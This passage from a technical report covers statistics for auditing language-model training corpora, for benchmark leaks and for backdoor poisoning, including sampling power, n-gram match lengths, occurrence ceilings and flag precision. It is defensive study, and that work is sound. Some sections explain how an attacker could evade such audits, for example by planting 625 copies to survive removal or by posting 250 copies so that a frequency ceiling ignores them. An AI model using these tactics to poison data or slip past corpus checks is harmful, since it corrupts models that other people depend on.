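These figures assume that the check misses planted records independently, which is often wrong for text. An attacker may reword all 250 documents in the same way, and a check that misses one will then probably miss the rest. Suppose a check finds every copy of 80% of poisons and no copies of the other 20%. Its average sensitivity is 80%, but its power against a randomly chosen poison cannot exceed 80%, however many documents the auditor reads.

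In *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (1998), Cameron and Baldock pointed out that most veterinary surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their formula allows for a finite population and for both false negatives and false positives. The simpler formulas here allow for missed records but not for false flags, so they apply only if somebody reviews each flag before the auditor reports contamination.

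### Why small samples are enough for cattle

Disease surveys often test only a few dozen animals, partly because officials usually look for a fixed prevalence rather than a fixed number of infected animals. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, a guide from APHIS, the animal-health service of the US Department of Agriculture, compares the two for a test with 86% sensitivity. To detect a disease at 10% prevalence, an inspector needs to test 33 animals from a herd of 1,000 and still only 33 from a herd of 100,000, because the larger herd would contain 10,000 infected animals rather than 100. To detect a disease that has infected 10 animals, however, the inspector needs to test 59 from a herd of 200 and 300 from a herd of 1,000, about 30% of the herd in both cases.

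Judging by Souly and colleagues' experiment, backdoor poisoning resembles the second situation, so an auditor looking for 250 planted documents has to read 1.2% of the corpus however large it gets. That is 1.2 million documents in a corpus of 100 million and 120 million in a corpus of 10 billion. If the auditor always samples 12 million documents, the chance of including a planted one falls as the corpus grows, reaching 26% at 10 billion documents.

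The required confidence also depends on how often audits happen. APHIS recommends 95% in most situations but suggests 99% for inspectors who sample many shipments. At 95%, an inspector who samples 100 shipments a month could fail to detect infection in as many as five of them. A developer who buys or crawls data in many batches has the same reason to require higher confidence for each batch.

### Finding one, counting them and removing them

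An auditor needs only one confirmed planted record to show that contamination exists. *FLUX* reports a scan in which decon flagged 243 of about 62 million documents. If all of those flags were correct, a random sample of about 760,000 documents would have had a 95% chance of including at least one contaminated document. Finding contamination from a particular benchmark would have required a larger sample. Of the 243 documents, 117 overlapped with MMLU, so an auditor would have needed to sample about 1.6 million documents for the same chance of including one of them. Only one document overlapped with OpenBookQA, and a 95% chance of including it would have required sampling 95% of the corpus, or about 59 million documents.

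An auditor may prefer to find two planted records, because comparing them can reveal what they share, such as a trigger. In the running example, a sample must contain 1.9% of the corpus, or about 19 million documents, to have a 95% chance of including at least two.

Estimating the amount of contamination takes a much larger sample than detecting it. If an auditor reads 12 million documents, 1.2% of the corpus, and finds one that is planted, the best estimate is 1 ÷ 0.012, or about 83 in the whole corpus, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 460. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European report on animal and human disease, warns that one positive test does not let officials conclude that prevalence is above their chosen threshold, even though they can conclude with a stated confidence that it is below the threshold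 if every test is negative.

Suppose that the auditor wants an estimate within 20% of the true number, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the sample size, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, sets out for animal surveys, is

m = z²NP(1 − P) ÷ [(N − 1)ε²P² + z²P(1 − P)],

where P is the expected prevalence, ε is the tolerable relative error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Stevenson's example is a cattle disease with a prevalence of 15%, for which 545 animals are enough. With N at one billion, P at 2.5 in 10 million and ε at 0.2, the formula gives 278 million documents, which is 28% of the corpus. The precision depends mainly on how many planted records the auditor finds, and a sample of that size would include about 69 of them.

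Removal is harder still, since deleting the planted records found in a 1.2% sample would remove three of the 250 on average. The probability that a sample includes all of them is about f^K, so a 95% chance requires

f = 0.95^(1/250) = 0.9998.

For a 95% chance of finding every planted record, the auditor could leave only about 205,000 of the billion documents unread. Even if the auditor scanned every document, the check would need a sensitivity of 99.98% to reach the same chance. At 80% sensitivity, it would miss about 50 planted records.

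Removing most of the poison may be enough to stop an attack. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 poisoned documents succeeded and 100 failed, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. That requires s × f to be at least 60%. A small sample falls far short of that, but a full scan could reach it. An attacker who expected the scan could plant 625 documents so that 250 remained after 60% were removed. A hit in a small sample can still help with removal if it reveals the site the poison came from or supplies new wording to search for.

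### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor checks m documents and finds nothing, the prevalence could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^m = 0.05 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ m.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications. They credited it to Hanley and recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed the rule in 1975, and it now appears in regulatory guidance on drug side effects that no trial patient has had.

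If a check of one million sampled documents finds no planted ones, the upper limit on the contamination rate is three per million. A corpus of a billion documents could then still contain up to about 3,000 planted documents, 12 times as many as in the running example. With a sensitivity of s and a sample of m documents, the limit is 3 ÷ (s × m), so a check that detects only 50% of planted documents doubles the possible number to about 6,000.

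The rule becomes too pessimistic when the sample covers much of the corpus. Solving the fraction formula for K instead gives

K = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − sf).

If the check is perfect and covers half of the corpus, the limit is 4.3, so a clean result rules out five or more planted records at the 95% level. The rule of three gives a limit of six. *Missing data as data* gives the example of asking a city's residents about burglaries, where hearing of none from 99% of them is much better evidence than hearing of none from 10%.

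A limit of 3,000 means that if there were more than 3,000 planted documents, the sample would very probably have included at least one. It does not mean that 3,000 are likely. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the logic behind surveys for infection in animals. Officials hypothesize that the disease is present at or above a chosen level, the design prevalence, and reject that hypothesis if a clean result would then have been sufficiently improbable. This method can never prove complete absence, which would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

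For backdoors, a sensible design prevalence is the smallest amount known to do harm. Against 250 planted documents in a billion, a sample of a million has a power of

1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 = 22%,

so it would come up clean 78% of the time even though the corpus was contaminated. Clean samples do add up, provided that the auditors draw them independently. Twelve groups that each checked a different random million would together have a power of 95%.

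Whether the corpus is probably clean is a separate question, and its answer depends on how likely contamination was to begin with. Sergeant gives the formula. If q is the prior probability of contamination at the design level, and the check has no false positives after review, then

probability of freedom = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − q × power).

If q is 50%, checking one million records and finding none planted raises the probability that the corpus is free of such contamination from 50% to only 56%. Checking 12 million and finding none raises it to 95%.

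*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using prior information in this way. It objects to upper limits mainly because they can mislead people who put them into later calculations, for example by treating 3,000 as the expected number of planted documents when deciding how much to spend on a clean-up. The criticism is fair, but the prior is harder to justify for poisoning than for a cattle disease, because veterinarians have records of past outbreaks, whereas nobody knows how often attackers have poisoned a training corpus. It is safer to report the sample's power, which doesn't depend on q, and let readers apply their own prior.

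### The samples in *The Lexical Imprint*

Kim, Chung and colleagues (*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, 2026) investigated whether a model scores better on a benchmark when its training corpus uses words in similar proportions. Leaked test items could produce the same pattern, so they searched for overlap. They indexed the word 13-grams in 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks and scanned samples of up to a million documents from each of four open corpora. For nine benchmarks, less than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. The highest figure was 11.25%, for the reading benchmark BoolQ in a corpus of educational web pages.

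Like Xu and colleagues' rates, these percentages are shares of benchmark items, not of documents, so they can't be used as the prevalence p in the formulas above. In *FLUX*, 243 documents overlapped with 517 items. The percentages also depend on the sample size. The version of DCLM that Kim and colleagues used has 630 million documents, so a sample of a million has a 1 in 630 chance of including any particular one. The sample would miss an item that had leaked into a single document more than 99.8% of the time, and an item that had leaked into 100 documents 85% of the time.

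A comparison with Xu and colleagues' searches suggests how large this effect may be. They classed 32.3% of the ARC-Easy items they tested as dirty in DCLM-baseline, while Kim and colleagues found matches for 0.02% of ARC-Easy items in their DCLM sample. Sampling could easily explain the whole gap. If 32.3% of the items had each leaked into one document, a 1-in-630 sample would be expected to match about 0.05% of all the items. But sampling need not be the only cause, because the two groups used different matching rules and may not have drawn on the same documents.

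Kim and colleagues also scanned all of DCLM. They removed every document that shared a 13-gram with any benchmark, which was 0.13% of the 630 million documents, or about 820,000. That is 1,300 per million, over 300 times the rate in *FLUX*. A single 13-gram was enough for removal, and the index included reading passages as well as questions, so the higher rate doesn't show that DCLM had 300 times as many leaks. Kim and colleagues attribute the matches in the three most affected benchmarks to passages, not leaked answers.

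They then used three selection methods to build new training sets of 126 million documents each from what remained, and scanned a million documents from each. They found no matches. By the rule of three, each set could still contain up to

126,000,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 378

matching documents. If there had been 250 in one of the sets, a random million would have had an 86% chance of including at least one. The case for these sets being free of 13-gram matches therefore depends mostly on the full scan, and the samples are a test of whether the removal worked.

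### Planted records from the same source

Planted records often come from the same place. An attacker may control one website, or a leaked benchmark may sit in one dataset copied into the corpus. This clustering doesn't affect the chance of finding a planted record if the auditor draws documents at random from the whole corpus, because every planted document has the same chance f of being in the sample wherever it is. Clustering does make planted records harder to find if the auditor samples whole files or websites.

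Suppose the running example's corpus is stored in 1,000 shards of a million documents each. An outside researcher may find it easiest to download 12 shards and read everything in them, which comes to the usual 12 million documents. If the 250 planted documents are scattered at random, the chance of including at least one is still 95%. If all 250 are in one shard, the chance is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. When the researcher reads whole shards, the chance depends on how many are contaminated. With five contaminated shards, the researcher needs to read about 45% of all the shards for a 95% chance. Developers can avoid this problem by shuffling their documents thoroughly before dividing them into shards, which makes each shard a random sample.

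Stevenson describes the usual correction for clustering, the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

b is the number of units sampled from each cluster, and ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of total variation that lies between clusters. Dividing the sample size by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independently drawn units that would be equally informative. In Stevenson's example, a survey of cooking stoves with 75 households sampled per village and a ρ of 0.20, D is 15.8.

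Corpora can have a much smaller ρ but a much larger design effect, because their clusters are so big. If all 250 planted documents are in one shard of a million, ρ is only about 0.00025, but the cluster size b is a million, so the design effect D is about 250. The 12 million documents are then equivalent to about 48,000 independent ones, and 48,000 ÷ 4,000,000 gives the same 1.2% chance as before.

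Stratified sampling restores the lost power without requiring the auditor to read more documents. The auditor treats each of the 1,000 shards as a stratum and draws 12,000 documents at random from each. If all 250 planted documents are in one shard, each has a 1.2% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of including at least one is back to 95%. The auditor needs access to every shard, which may be the difficult part.

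An auditor who knows where planted records are more likely to be can do better by sampling those places more heavily. This is called risk-based sampling. Suppose that pages with comment sections make up 3.4% of the running example's corpus, the share that Graf and colleagues found, and that each of these 34 million documents is 20 times as likely to be planted as any other document. The expected share of the planted records on them is

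(20 × 0.034) ÷ (20 × 0.034 + 0.966) = 41%,

or about 103 of the 250. The auditor can then get a 95% chance of including one by reading 2.9% of those pages, which is just under a million documents instead of 12 million.

The saving depends on the factor of 20, which is invented here and would be a guess in practice. If pages with comments were no riskier than others, the same sample would have a 22% chance of including a planted record, and if the attacker had avoided those pages, it would have no chance. OCC's *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for US bank examiners, allows examiners to use a sample chosen by judgment to inform their conclusions, but only a random sample supports an inference about the whole population. An auditor can meet this requirement by drawing at random within each stratum and reserving part of the sample for documents that seem safe. An attacker who knows which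 pages auditors favour can post elsewhere, where a random draw from the whole corpus could still find the planted records.

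## How long must a match be before it counts as a copy?

The check needs a minimum length for a match. If the minimum is too short, unrelated documents match because they happen to share a few words. If it is too long, the check misses short copies and copies with small edits. An auditor can start choosing a minimum by working out how many matches chance alone would produce.

### Matches by chance

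Suppose an n-gram can start at N positions in a corpus and the reference text contains M different n-grams. There are then N × M pairs that might match. If two words taken at random from running text are the same with probability c, and each word is independent of its neighbours, two unrelated n-grams match with probability c^n.

It is convenient to write c as 2^(−h), where h is the collision entropy, measured in bits per word. Text with an h of 6 produces as many coincidences as if writers drew every word at random from 2^6 = 64 equally likely words. The expected number of chance matches is then

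N × M × 2^(−hn).

Setting this to one and solving for n gives

n = log₂(N × M) ÷ h.

For a corpus of 10 trillion positions (N) and a reference text of one million n-grams (M), N × M is 10^19, and its base-2 logarithm is 63.1.

| h, in bits per word | Equivalent number of equally likely words | 63.1 ÷ h | Whole words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 12.6 | 13 |
| 6 | 64 | 10.5 | 11 |
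| 8 | 256 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.3 | 7 |

The right row for English is probably near the middle. The word "the" makes up roughly 6% of ordinary English text, so two random words are both "the" with probability 0.06² = 0.0036. That alone limits h to about 8 bits, and the other common words bring it down to about 7. Grammar lowers it further, because a writer who has written "on the other" very often continues with "hand". A value of 10 is realistic only if the auditor removes common words before cutting the text into n-grams, as *MixtureVitae* did. Its 13-grams therefore span well over 13 words of the original text.

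The length needed depends much more on h than on the size of the corpus. A corpus ten times as large adds 3.3 bits to the logarithm, which at an h of 6 lengthens the required match by about half a word. Halving the reference text subtracts one bit. A million is a reasonable order of magnitude for M, since Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) indexed about 467,000 different 13-grams from 27,201 pieces of benchmark text in *MiST*, a report on language models for cybersecurity. At an h of 6, each word added to the n-gram divides the expected number of chance matches by 64, so it falls from 8.7 for 10 words to 0.14 for 11 and 0.00003 for 13.

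### Why real text matches more often

The formula assumes that the corpus and the reference text were written independently. Much real text was not, because people quote each other, reprint the same licence and paste the same instructions at the top of every exam. Two documents that reproduce the same 100-word clause will match at any n up to 100. Increasing n removes coincidental matches very quickly, but it doesn't remove a match on a quotation until n exceeds the quotation's length.

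To build the training data for *MiST*, Ovadia and colleagues removed any sample that shared a single run of 13 words with the benchmarks. For a corpus of a billion words and 467,000 reference n-grams, at an h of 6, the formula predicts 0.0000000015 chance matches, but their decontamination removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples. That figure also includes other steps, such as dropping records of the specific software vulnerabilities that the benchmarks ask about. They note that cybersecurity benchmarks and training data often draw on the same public records. Their reference text also included the benchmarks' task instructions, which are boilerplate that can match a sample containing no test question.

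OpenAI had the same problem in 2020 with the training data for GPT-3, an early large language model. It found that 94% of the items in DROP shared an n-gram with the corpus, but every matching document contained only the passage that the questions were about, not the questions or answers. Accidental matches on short wording were a much smaller problem in Xu and colleagues' benchmark searches, where 1% to 3% of the flagged items matched unrelated text.

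An auditor can therefore use the formula to rule out lengths that are too short, but can't use it to show that a longer match is a copy of the planted text. Someone still has to decide whether the shared words are distinctive.

### Words, tokens and characters

A match length means little without its unit, because people might describe both a 13-word rule and a 13-token rule as "13-gram overlap". *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversion of three quarters of a word per token, which makes 13 tokens just under 10 words. At an h of 6, a 13-word rule would produce 0.00003 chance matches in the 10-trillion-position corpus, while a 13-token rule would produce about 25, several hundred thousand times as many.

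Tao and colleagues were checking machine-written textbooks in English and Chinese, so they counted an English word as one unit and a Chinese character as half a unit. Their 13-gram therefore covers 13 English words or 26 Chinese characters.

The table compares several rules. The conversions assume six characters per English word, including the space.

| Rule | Length of one n-gram | In English words | What counts as contaminated |
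|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training filter (2020) | 13 words | 13 | Any match, unless the n-gram is very common |
| Ovadia and colleagues | 13 words | 13 | Any match |
| Tao and colleagues | 13 words or 26 Chinese characters | 13 | Any match |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 characters | About 8 | At least 80% of an item's substrings found in the corpus |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens | About 6 | A weighted score of at least 0.85 |
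| decon, sample settings | 5 tokens | About 4 | A weighted score of at least 0.8 |

The shorter n-grams in this table are too short for a single match to be evidence of copying. By the formula, 8-token n-grams would produce about 150 million chance matches in the 10-trillion-position corpus, and 50-character substrings about 9,000. The rules that use them compensate by requiring many matches at once.

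Long n-grams cause a different problem, because a reference text shorter than n words contains no n-grams. When OpenAI checked GPT-3's benchmarks for contamination, it therefore set n separately for each one, at a length that 95% of the benchmark's items reached. It capped n at 13 words and, for ordinary text, kept it to at least 8, because shorter lengths gave too many spurious matches. Benchmark items of fewer than 8 words went unchecked.

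### One match, a share of the text or the longest match

Flagging a document for a single match is the simplest rule, and it suits planted text that makes up only a small part of a page. However, it is more likely to flag long documents. OpenAI at first removed a whole document for one shared 13-gram, but found that this penalised books too heavily. For example, a book could be removed because a benchmark passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of it.

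Other developers have measured how much of the text matches. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes three versions. For PaLM, Google used the proportion of n-grams that also occur in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta allowed a set number of mismatched tokens within a match. Singh and colleagues (2024) built on the Llama 2 method but counted only the longest matching span instead of adding up all the matches.

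An invented example shows how the choice of match length matters. An exam question has 40 words, and the first 15 are standard instructions. It contains 40 − 13 + 1 = 28 word-level 13-grams. One web page is an unrelated exam with the same instructions, another is a copy of the question with the 20th word changed, and a third is an exact copy.

| Page | Shared 13-grams | Share of the question's 13-grams | Longest exact match | Longest match allowing one changed word |
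|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated exam | 3 | 11% | 15 words | 15 words |
| Copy with one word changed | 15 | 54% | 20 words | 40 words |
| Exact copy | 28 | 100% | 40 words | 40 words |

Accepting any match flags all three pages, including the unrelated exam, while requiring an 80% share finds only the exact copy. Requiring a match of at least 16 words separates both copies from the unrelated exam, but this is the same as flagging any shared 16-gram. Measuring the longest match is more useful when the check allows a mismatch. The longest match is then 40 words for the edited copy and 15 for the unrelated exam, so any threshold between those lengths separates them.

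The share of matching n-grams can also be measured against either the reference text or the document. Suppose a 1,000-word page includes a 37-word comment from an attacker. The comment contains 25 of the page's 988 word 13-grams. If the auditor has the comment as a reference text, 100% of the reference's 13-grams match, but only 2.5% of the page's do. A threshold on the document's share would miss the comment at almost any sensible setting.

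The same arithmetic applies when an auditor catches one poisoned page and uses the whole page as the reference text. Other pages that carry the comment would share only 2.5% of that text, so the check would miss them. The auditor has to extract the suspicious passage first and use only that as the reference, or use a rule that flags a page on a single match.

### A rule that was too short

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a check whose n-grams were far too short. They were training a small model to label messages to and from chatbots as safe or unsafe, mainly in Russian and English, and wanted to keep the messages in four test sets out of its training data. An early version of their check compared character 4-grams, but they abandoned it because it removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows.

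Four-character matching fails because a run such as "tion" occurs in a great many English words, and a 100-character message contains 97 runs that could each match the test sets. Overlap at that length shows little more than that two messages are in the same language.

Oblakov and colleagues switched to word 3-grams, and at some stages of assembly they dropped any row with more than 50% overlap. But for most of the released corpus, they dropped a row only if the entire message matched a test message of at least 40 characters. They marked near matches for later audit instead of deleting them. A stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian messages, which they had paired with harmful ones on the same topics.

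The looser rule let real copies through. When Oblakov and colleagues scanned the finished corpus, 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts in one test set overlapped with it, even though that set had been among the reference texts. The overlaps included 176 verbatim copies with meaningful content. The rule may have missed some copies because it compared whole messages, and so could not detect a prompt inside a longer message, or because its 40-character minimum excluded short prompts. The leak had little effect on the score in this case, as removing the 199 exact matches from the test set changed F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, only from 0.8229 to 0.8230.

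Very short texts were still a problem in the final scan. Three messages in the two Russian development sets had exact matches in the training corpus, and all three were two-word greetings. When the researchers included texts as short as five words in the n-gram comparison, they found 11 more strong matches, all greetings or filler text. No threshold on the share of overlap can exclude such matches, because two people who write the same greeting produce texts that overlap 100%.

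### The decontamination of K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon is a family of six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers had to check up to 22 trillion training tokens for each model, so short n-grams would have produced an enormous number of chance hits. They used decon but lengthened the question n-grams from 5 tokens to 8. At an h of 6, the three extra tokens should cut chance hits by a factor of about 12,000.

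The change mostly affects where decon starts its search. Whether it flags a page still depends on the score, and the threshold was 0.85. If decon's usual weights apply, a page that includes the answer to an ordinary question must match 80% of the question by weight to be flagged, compared with 73% at the sample threshold of 0.8.

Longer n-grams also have drawbacks. "Which planet has the shortest day?" is about seven tokens long, including the question mark, so it may not contain a single 8-token n-gram. Changing one token also breaks up to eight n-grams instead of five, so a small edit removes more of the overlap.

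The K2-Horizon developers scanned every data source against 208 benchmarks but removed documents only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. This protects the published scores, but they knowingly left in documents that matched the other 190, so anyone who later tests a K2-Horizon model on one of those benchmarks may get an inflated score.

*K2-Horizon* reports that the removal covered 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. A match is one pairing of a document with a benchmark item. Two more datasets, still in progress at the time, had another 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents. The table gives the removals for some of the benchmarks.

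| Benchmark | Matches | Documents | Matches per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49,468 | 32,728 | 1.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8,417 | 4,516 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 5,218 | 966 | 5.4 |
| Codeforces | 3,826 | 3,730 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 1,619 | 1,462 | 1.1 |
| BigBenchHard, causal judgement | 565 | 32 | 17.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 0 | – |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 84.6% of the matches. The last column gives a clue to how the items got into the corpus. A document that contains 18 questions from one task is probably a copy of part of the dataset, but one with a single programming problem could be a blog post about that problem.

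About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would have lost only about one match in eight. The count does not measure how many edited copies scored below 0.85. The developers acknowledge that the scan would not find paraphrased or translated items.

Of the 37 datasets with any match, 35 had a contamination rate of 0.01% of documents or lower. The highest rate was 0.026%, in data that teaches models to reason and follow instructions, and the next highest was 0.017%, in machine-written texts that demonstrate types of reasoning and planning. (The second rate must refer to one part of that collection. Across all 1.1 billion of its documents, 0.017% would come to about 190,000, more than twice the number removed from the whole corpus.)

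The developers call contamination rare, which is reasonable when the main concern is a benchmark average. But 0.01% is 100 documents per million, 400 times the prevalence in the running example.

### What a single shared 13-gram finds

Tao and colleagues instead flagged a document for any shared 13-gram. They checked both the 686,000 textbooks they had generated and the source documents, which they had retrieved from a training corpus. They removed 579 books that matched benchmarks on which they report results. These books contained 22.9 million tokens, or about 0.07% of the generated text. The filter also flagged 12,825 source documents, which contained about 0.07% of the source tokens.

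The choice of reference text affected the amount flagged far more than it would in the chance calculation. Tao and colleagues had also matched the source documents against benchmarks that do not appear in their results. With those benchmarks included, the filter flagged 0.95 billion of about 86 billion tokens (1.1%), roughly 16 times as much as without them. Adding reference text brings in new quotations and stock phrases as well as new questions, and under this rule a match to any one of them is enough to trigger the filter.

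Tao and colleagues describe their counts as upper bounds on true leakage, because a document can be flagged for containing only a fragment of an item. That is correct for verbatim copies that share at least 13 consecutive words with the item. It doesn't hold for leakage in general because, as they also note, the counts omit paraphrases.

The share of text that different teams flagged varies widely.

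| Scan | Rule | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, DCLM | Any shared 13-word run | 0.13% of documents |
| Tao and colleagues, source documents | Any shared 13-gram, reported benchmarks only | 0.07% of tokens |
| *K2-Horizon*, most datasets | 8-token n-grams, score of 0.85 or higher | 0.01% of documents or lower |
| *FLUX* | decon | 0.0004% of documents |

As expected, the single-match rules are at the top. But the scans also differ in corpus and benchmarks, so these figures don't show how much of the variation is due to the rules. At Kim and colleagues' rate, a scan of a billion documents would produce 1.3 million flags, and 250 planted records would be hard to notice among them.

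Raising the threshold reduces the number of flags, but how much contamination it misses depends on what the auditor is looking for. Leaked test items usually keep most of their wording, so a share rule such as decon's suits them well. Poisoned documents may have only one sentence in common, so a single-match rule with n between 8 and 13 words is safer for finding them, if the reference text is short and free of stock phrases.

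### The occurrence ceiling

Developers who use single-match rules need a way to ignore boilerplate. They commonly count how often each matching n-gram occurs in the corpus and disregard any that occur more than a set number of times, usually about ten. The reasoning is that a sentence found in hundreds of documents is probably licence text or a proverb, while a leaked exam question should be rare.

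GPT-3's training filter ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of those OpenAI inspected were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text. When any other 13-gram matched, the filter cut out the 13-gram and 200 characters around it, threw away leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and removed the whole document if it had split into more than 10 pieces.

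NVIDIA built the same approach into NeMo Curator, its toolkit for preparing training data. The toolkit's guide, *Downstream Task Decontamination*, lists default settings of n-grams up to 13 words long and a ceiling of 10. At six characters per word, removing 200 characters on each side of a match deletes about 33 words before and after it, so a match anywhere in a typical 37-word planted comment nearly always removes the whole comment.

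In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used NeMo Curator on about 155 million English web documents that they were translating into 36 languages. They looked for n-grams of 8 to 13 units and removed whole documents. The three rules are almost the same, but they differ in what they count and in how they treat an n-gram that reaches the ceiling exactly.

| Rule | What it counts | N-grams it acts on | N-gram found exactly 10 times |
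|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Training documents with the n-gram | Found in 10 or fewer | Removed |
| NVIDIA | Occurrences in the corpus | "More than" 10 is too common, but only "fewer than" 10 leads to removal | Unclear |
| Idahl and colleagues | Occurrences in the corpus | Found fewer than 10 times | Kept |

A phrase that one document repeats 11 times would be exempt if the ceiling of 10 counts occurrences, but not if it counts documents. NVIDIA's guide also gives an example of "more aggressive removal settings" that lowers the ceiling from 10 to 5, but that change by itself exempts more n-grams and so removes less.

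The ceiling doesn't exclude all quotations. A passage that only a few websites quote stays under it and looks like a leak. Idahl and colleagues flagged 34,969 documents, 23,275 of them for matches with BoolQ, whose questions come with passages to read. (They give the overall rate as 0.0002%, but 34,969 out of 155 million is 0.02%, which agrees with their figures for the separate benchmarks.) They also trained a small model with and without the flagged documents and saw no consistent difference in its scores on five benchmarks. BoolQ was not among the five, so the test didn't measure the effect of the largest group of matches.

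### How 250 copies can escape

The more serious weakness is that the ceiling excludes frequently repeated text as harmless, even when it was planted. Suppose an attacker posts the same 37-word comment on 250 pages, all of which enter the corpus, and an auditor has the exact text. The comment contains 25 word-level 13-grams, and each now occurs 250 times. This is over the ceiling, so the check ignores all 25 and finds none of the planted records.

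With fewer copies, the same check works perfectly. The table assumes that the wording occurs nowhere else in the corpus.

| Identical copies planted | Found under GPT-3's rule | Found under Idahl and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker can benefit from the ceiling without knowing about it, because the easiest way to plant a text is to post it many times. Deduplication would solve the problem if the 250 documents were identical, because it would reduce the count to one. It doesn't help when the comment appears on 250 different pages, as in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

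Popular test questions can escape detection in the same way. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the 117,227 matches in K2-Horizon's data average roughly eight per question. Copies are unlikely to be evenly distributed, so a ceiling of 10 would probably have exempted many of the most widely copied questions. K2-Horizon's developers avoided this by using decon, whose weights depend on how many reference texts contain an n-gram and so don't change when more copies are posted on the web.

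A fixed ceiling also becomes a stricter test of rarity as corpora grow. Idahl and colleagues' source documents contained about 100 billion tokens, so a ceiling of 10 allowed one occurrence per 10 billion tokens. At the same rate, the ceiling for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 1,000, and 250 identical copies would be well below it. Scaling the ceiling would not have helped in the smaller corpus, where 250 copies are 25 times the limit.

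It is safer to identify boilerplate without using the suspect corpus, which is how *MixtureVitae* removed boilerplate from its index of benchmark n-grams. For a known poison, an auditor could count its n-grams in a web crawl from before the suspected attack. A licence clause would already be common in that crawl, while the attacker's sentence should be rare or absent.

If no older crawl is available, the auditor can keep the ceiling but list the n-grams that exceed it instead of discarding them. The list can't be longer than the index of reference n-grams, and the auditor can shorten it by merging neighbouring n-grams from the same passage into one entry. The 25 exempt n-grams of the planted comment would become a single line with a count of 250, which a reviewer could read in a few seconds.

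## How many of the flagged records will be false?

Even with a sensible match length and a good list of boilerplate, an overlap check will flag some clean documents. Planted records are so rare that these false flags can easily outnumber the true ones, even if the check wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of clean documents.

### The precision formula

Suppose a check reads N documents, of which a fraction p are planted. With sensitivity s, it flags N × p × s planted records. With a false-positive rate of a, it also flags N × (1 − p) × a clean ones. Precision is the planted share of all these flags:

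precision = sp ÷ (sp + a(1 − p)).

N cancels out, so scanning a smaller part of the corpus reduces the number of flags but doesn't make them more reliable. The table applies the formula to the running example, with 250 planted documents in a billion.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision, perfect sensitivity | Precision, sensitivity of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.12% |
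| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 20% | 11% |
| 2.5 in 10 million | 250 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 96% | 93% |

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the check correctly passes 99.99% of clean documents, but only one flag in 400 is true because planted documents are so rare. Before the check, the odds that a given document is planted are about 1 to 4 million. A flag multiplies those odds by s ÷ a, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, so even a perfectly sensitive check needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 4 million for half of its flags to be true.

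*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example of the same effect. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They then tried to identify the inserted documents from the probabilities the model assigned to their text. This tests a model rather than a corpus, but precision is calculated the same way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their main measure caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. If half of the candidates had been in the training data, 79% of the flags would be true. At a prevalence of 5%, 17% would be true, and at 0.2%, only 0.8% would be. At the prevalence in the running example, about one flag in a million would be true.

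### Showing that a check is good enough

To claim that at least half of the flags are true, an auditor must show that the false-positive rate is no higher than 2.5 in 10 million. By the rule of three, this requires testing 3 ÷ 0.00000025 = 12 million clean documents without a false flag. Finding no false flags in 10,000 clean pages only shows that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 false flags in the running example.

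A check that barely meets the standard will usually fail this test. If its true rate is exactly 2.5 in 10 million, it will produce an average of three false flags in 12 million documents, with a 5% chance of producing none. A check with one-tenth that rate would pass about 74% of the time. The auditor therefore needs either a check much better than the standard or a much larger set of clean documents.

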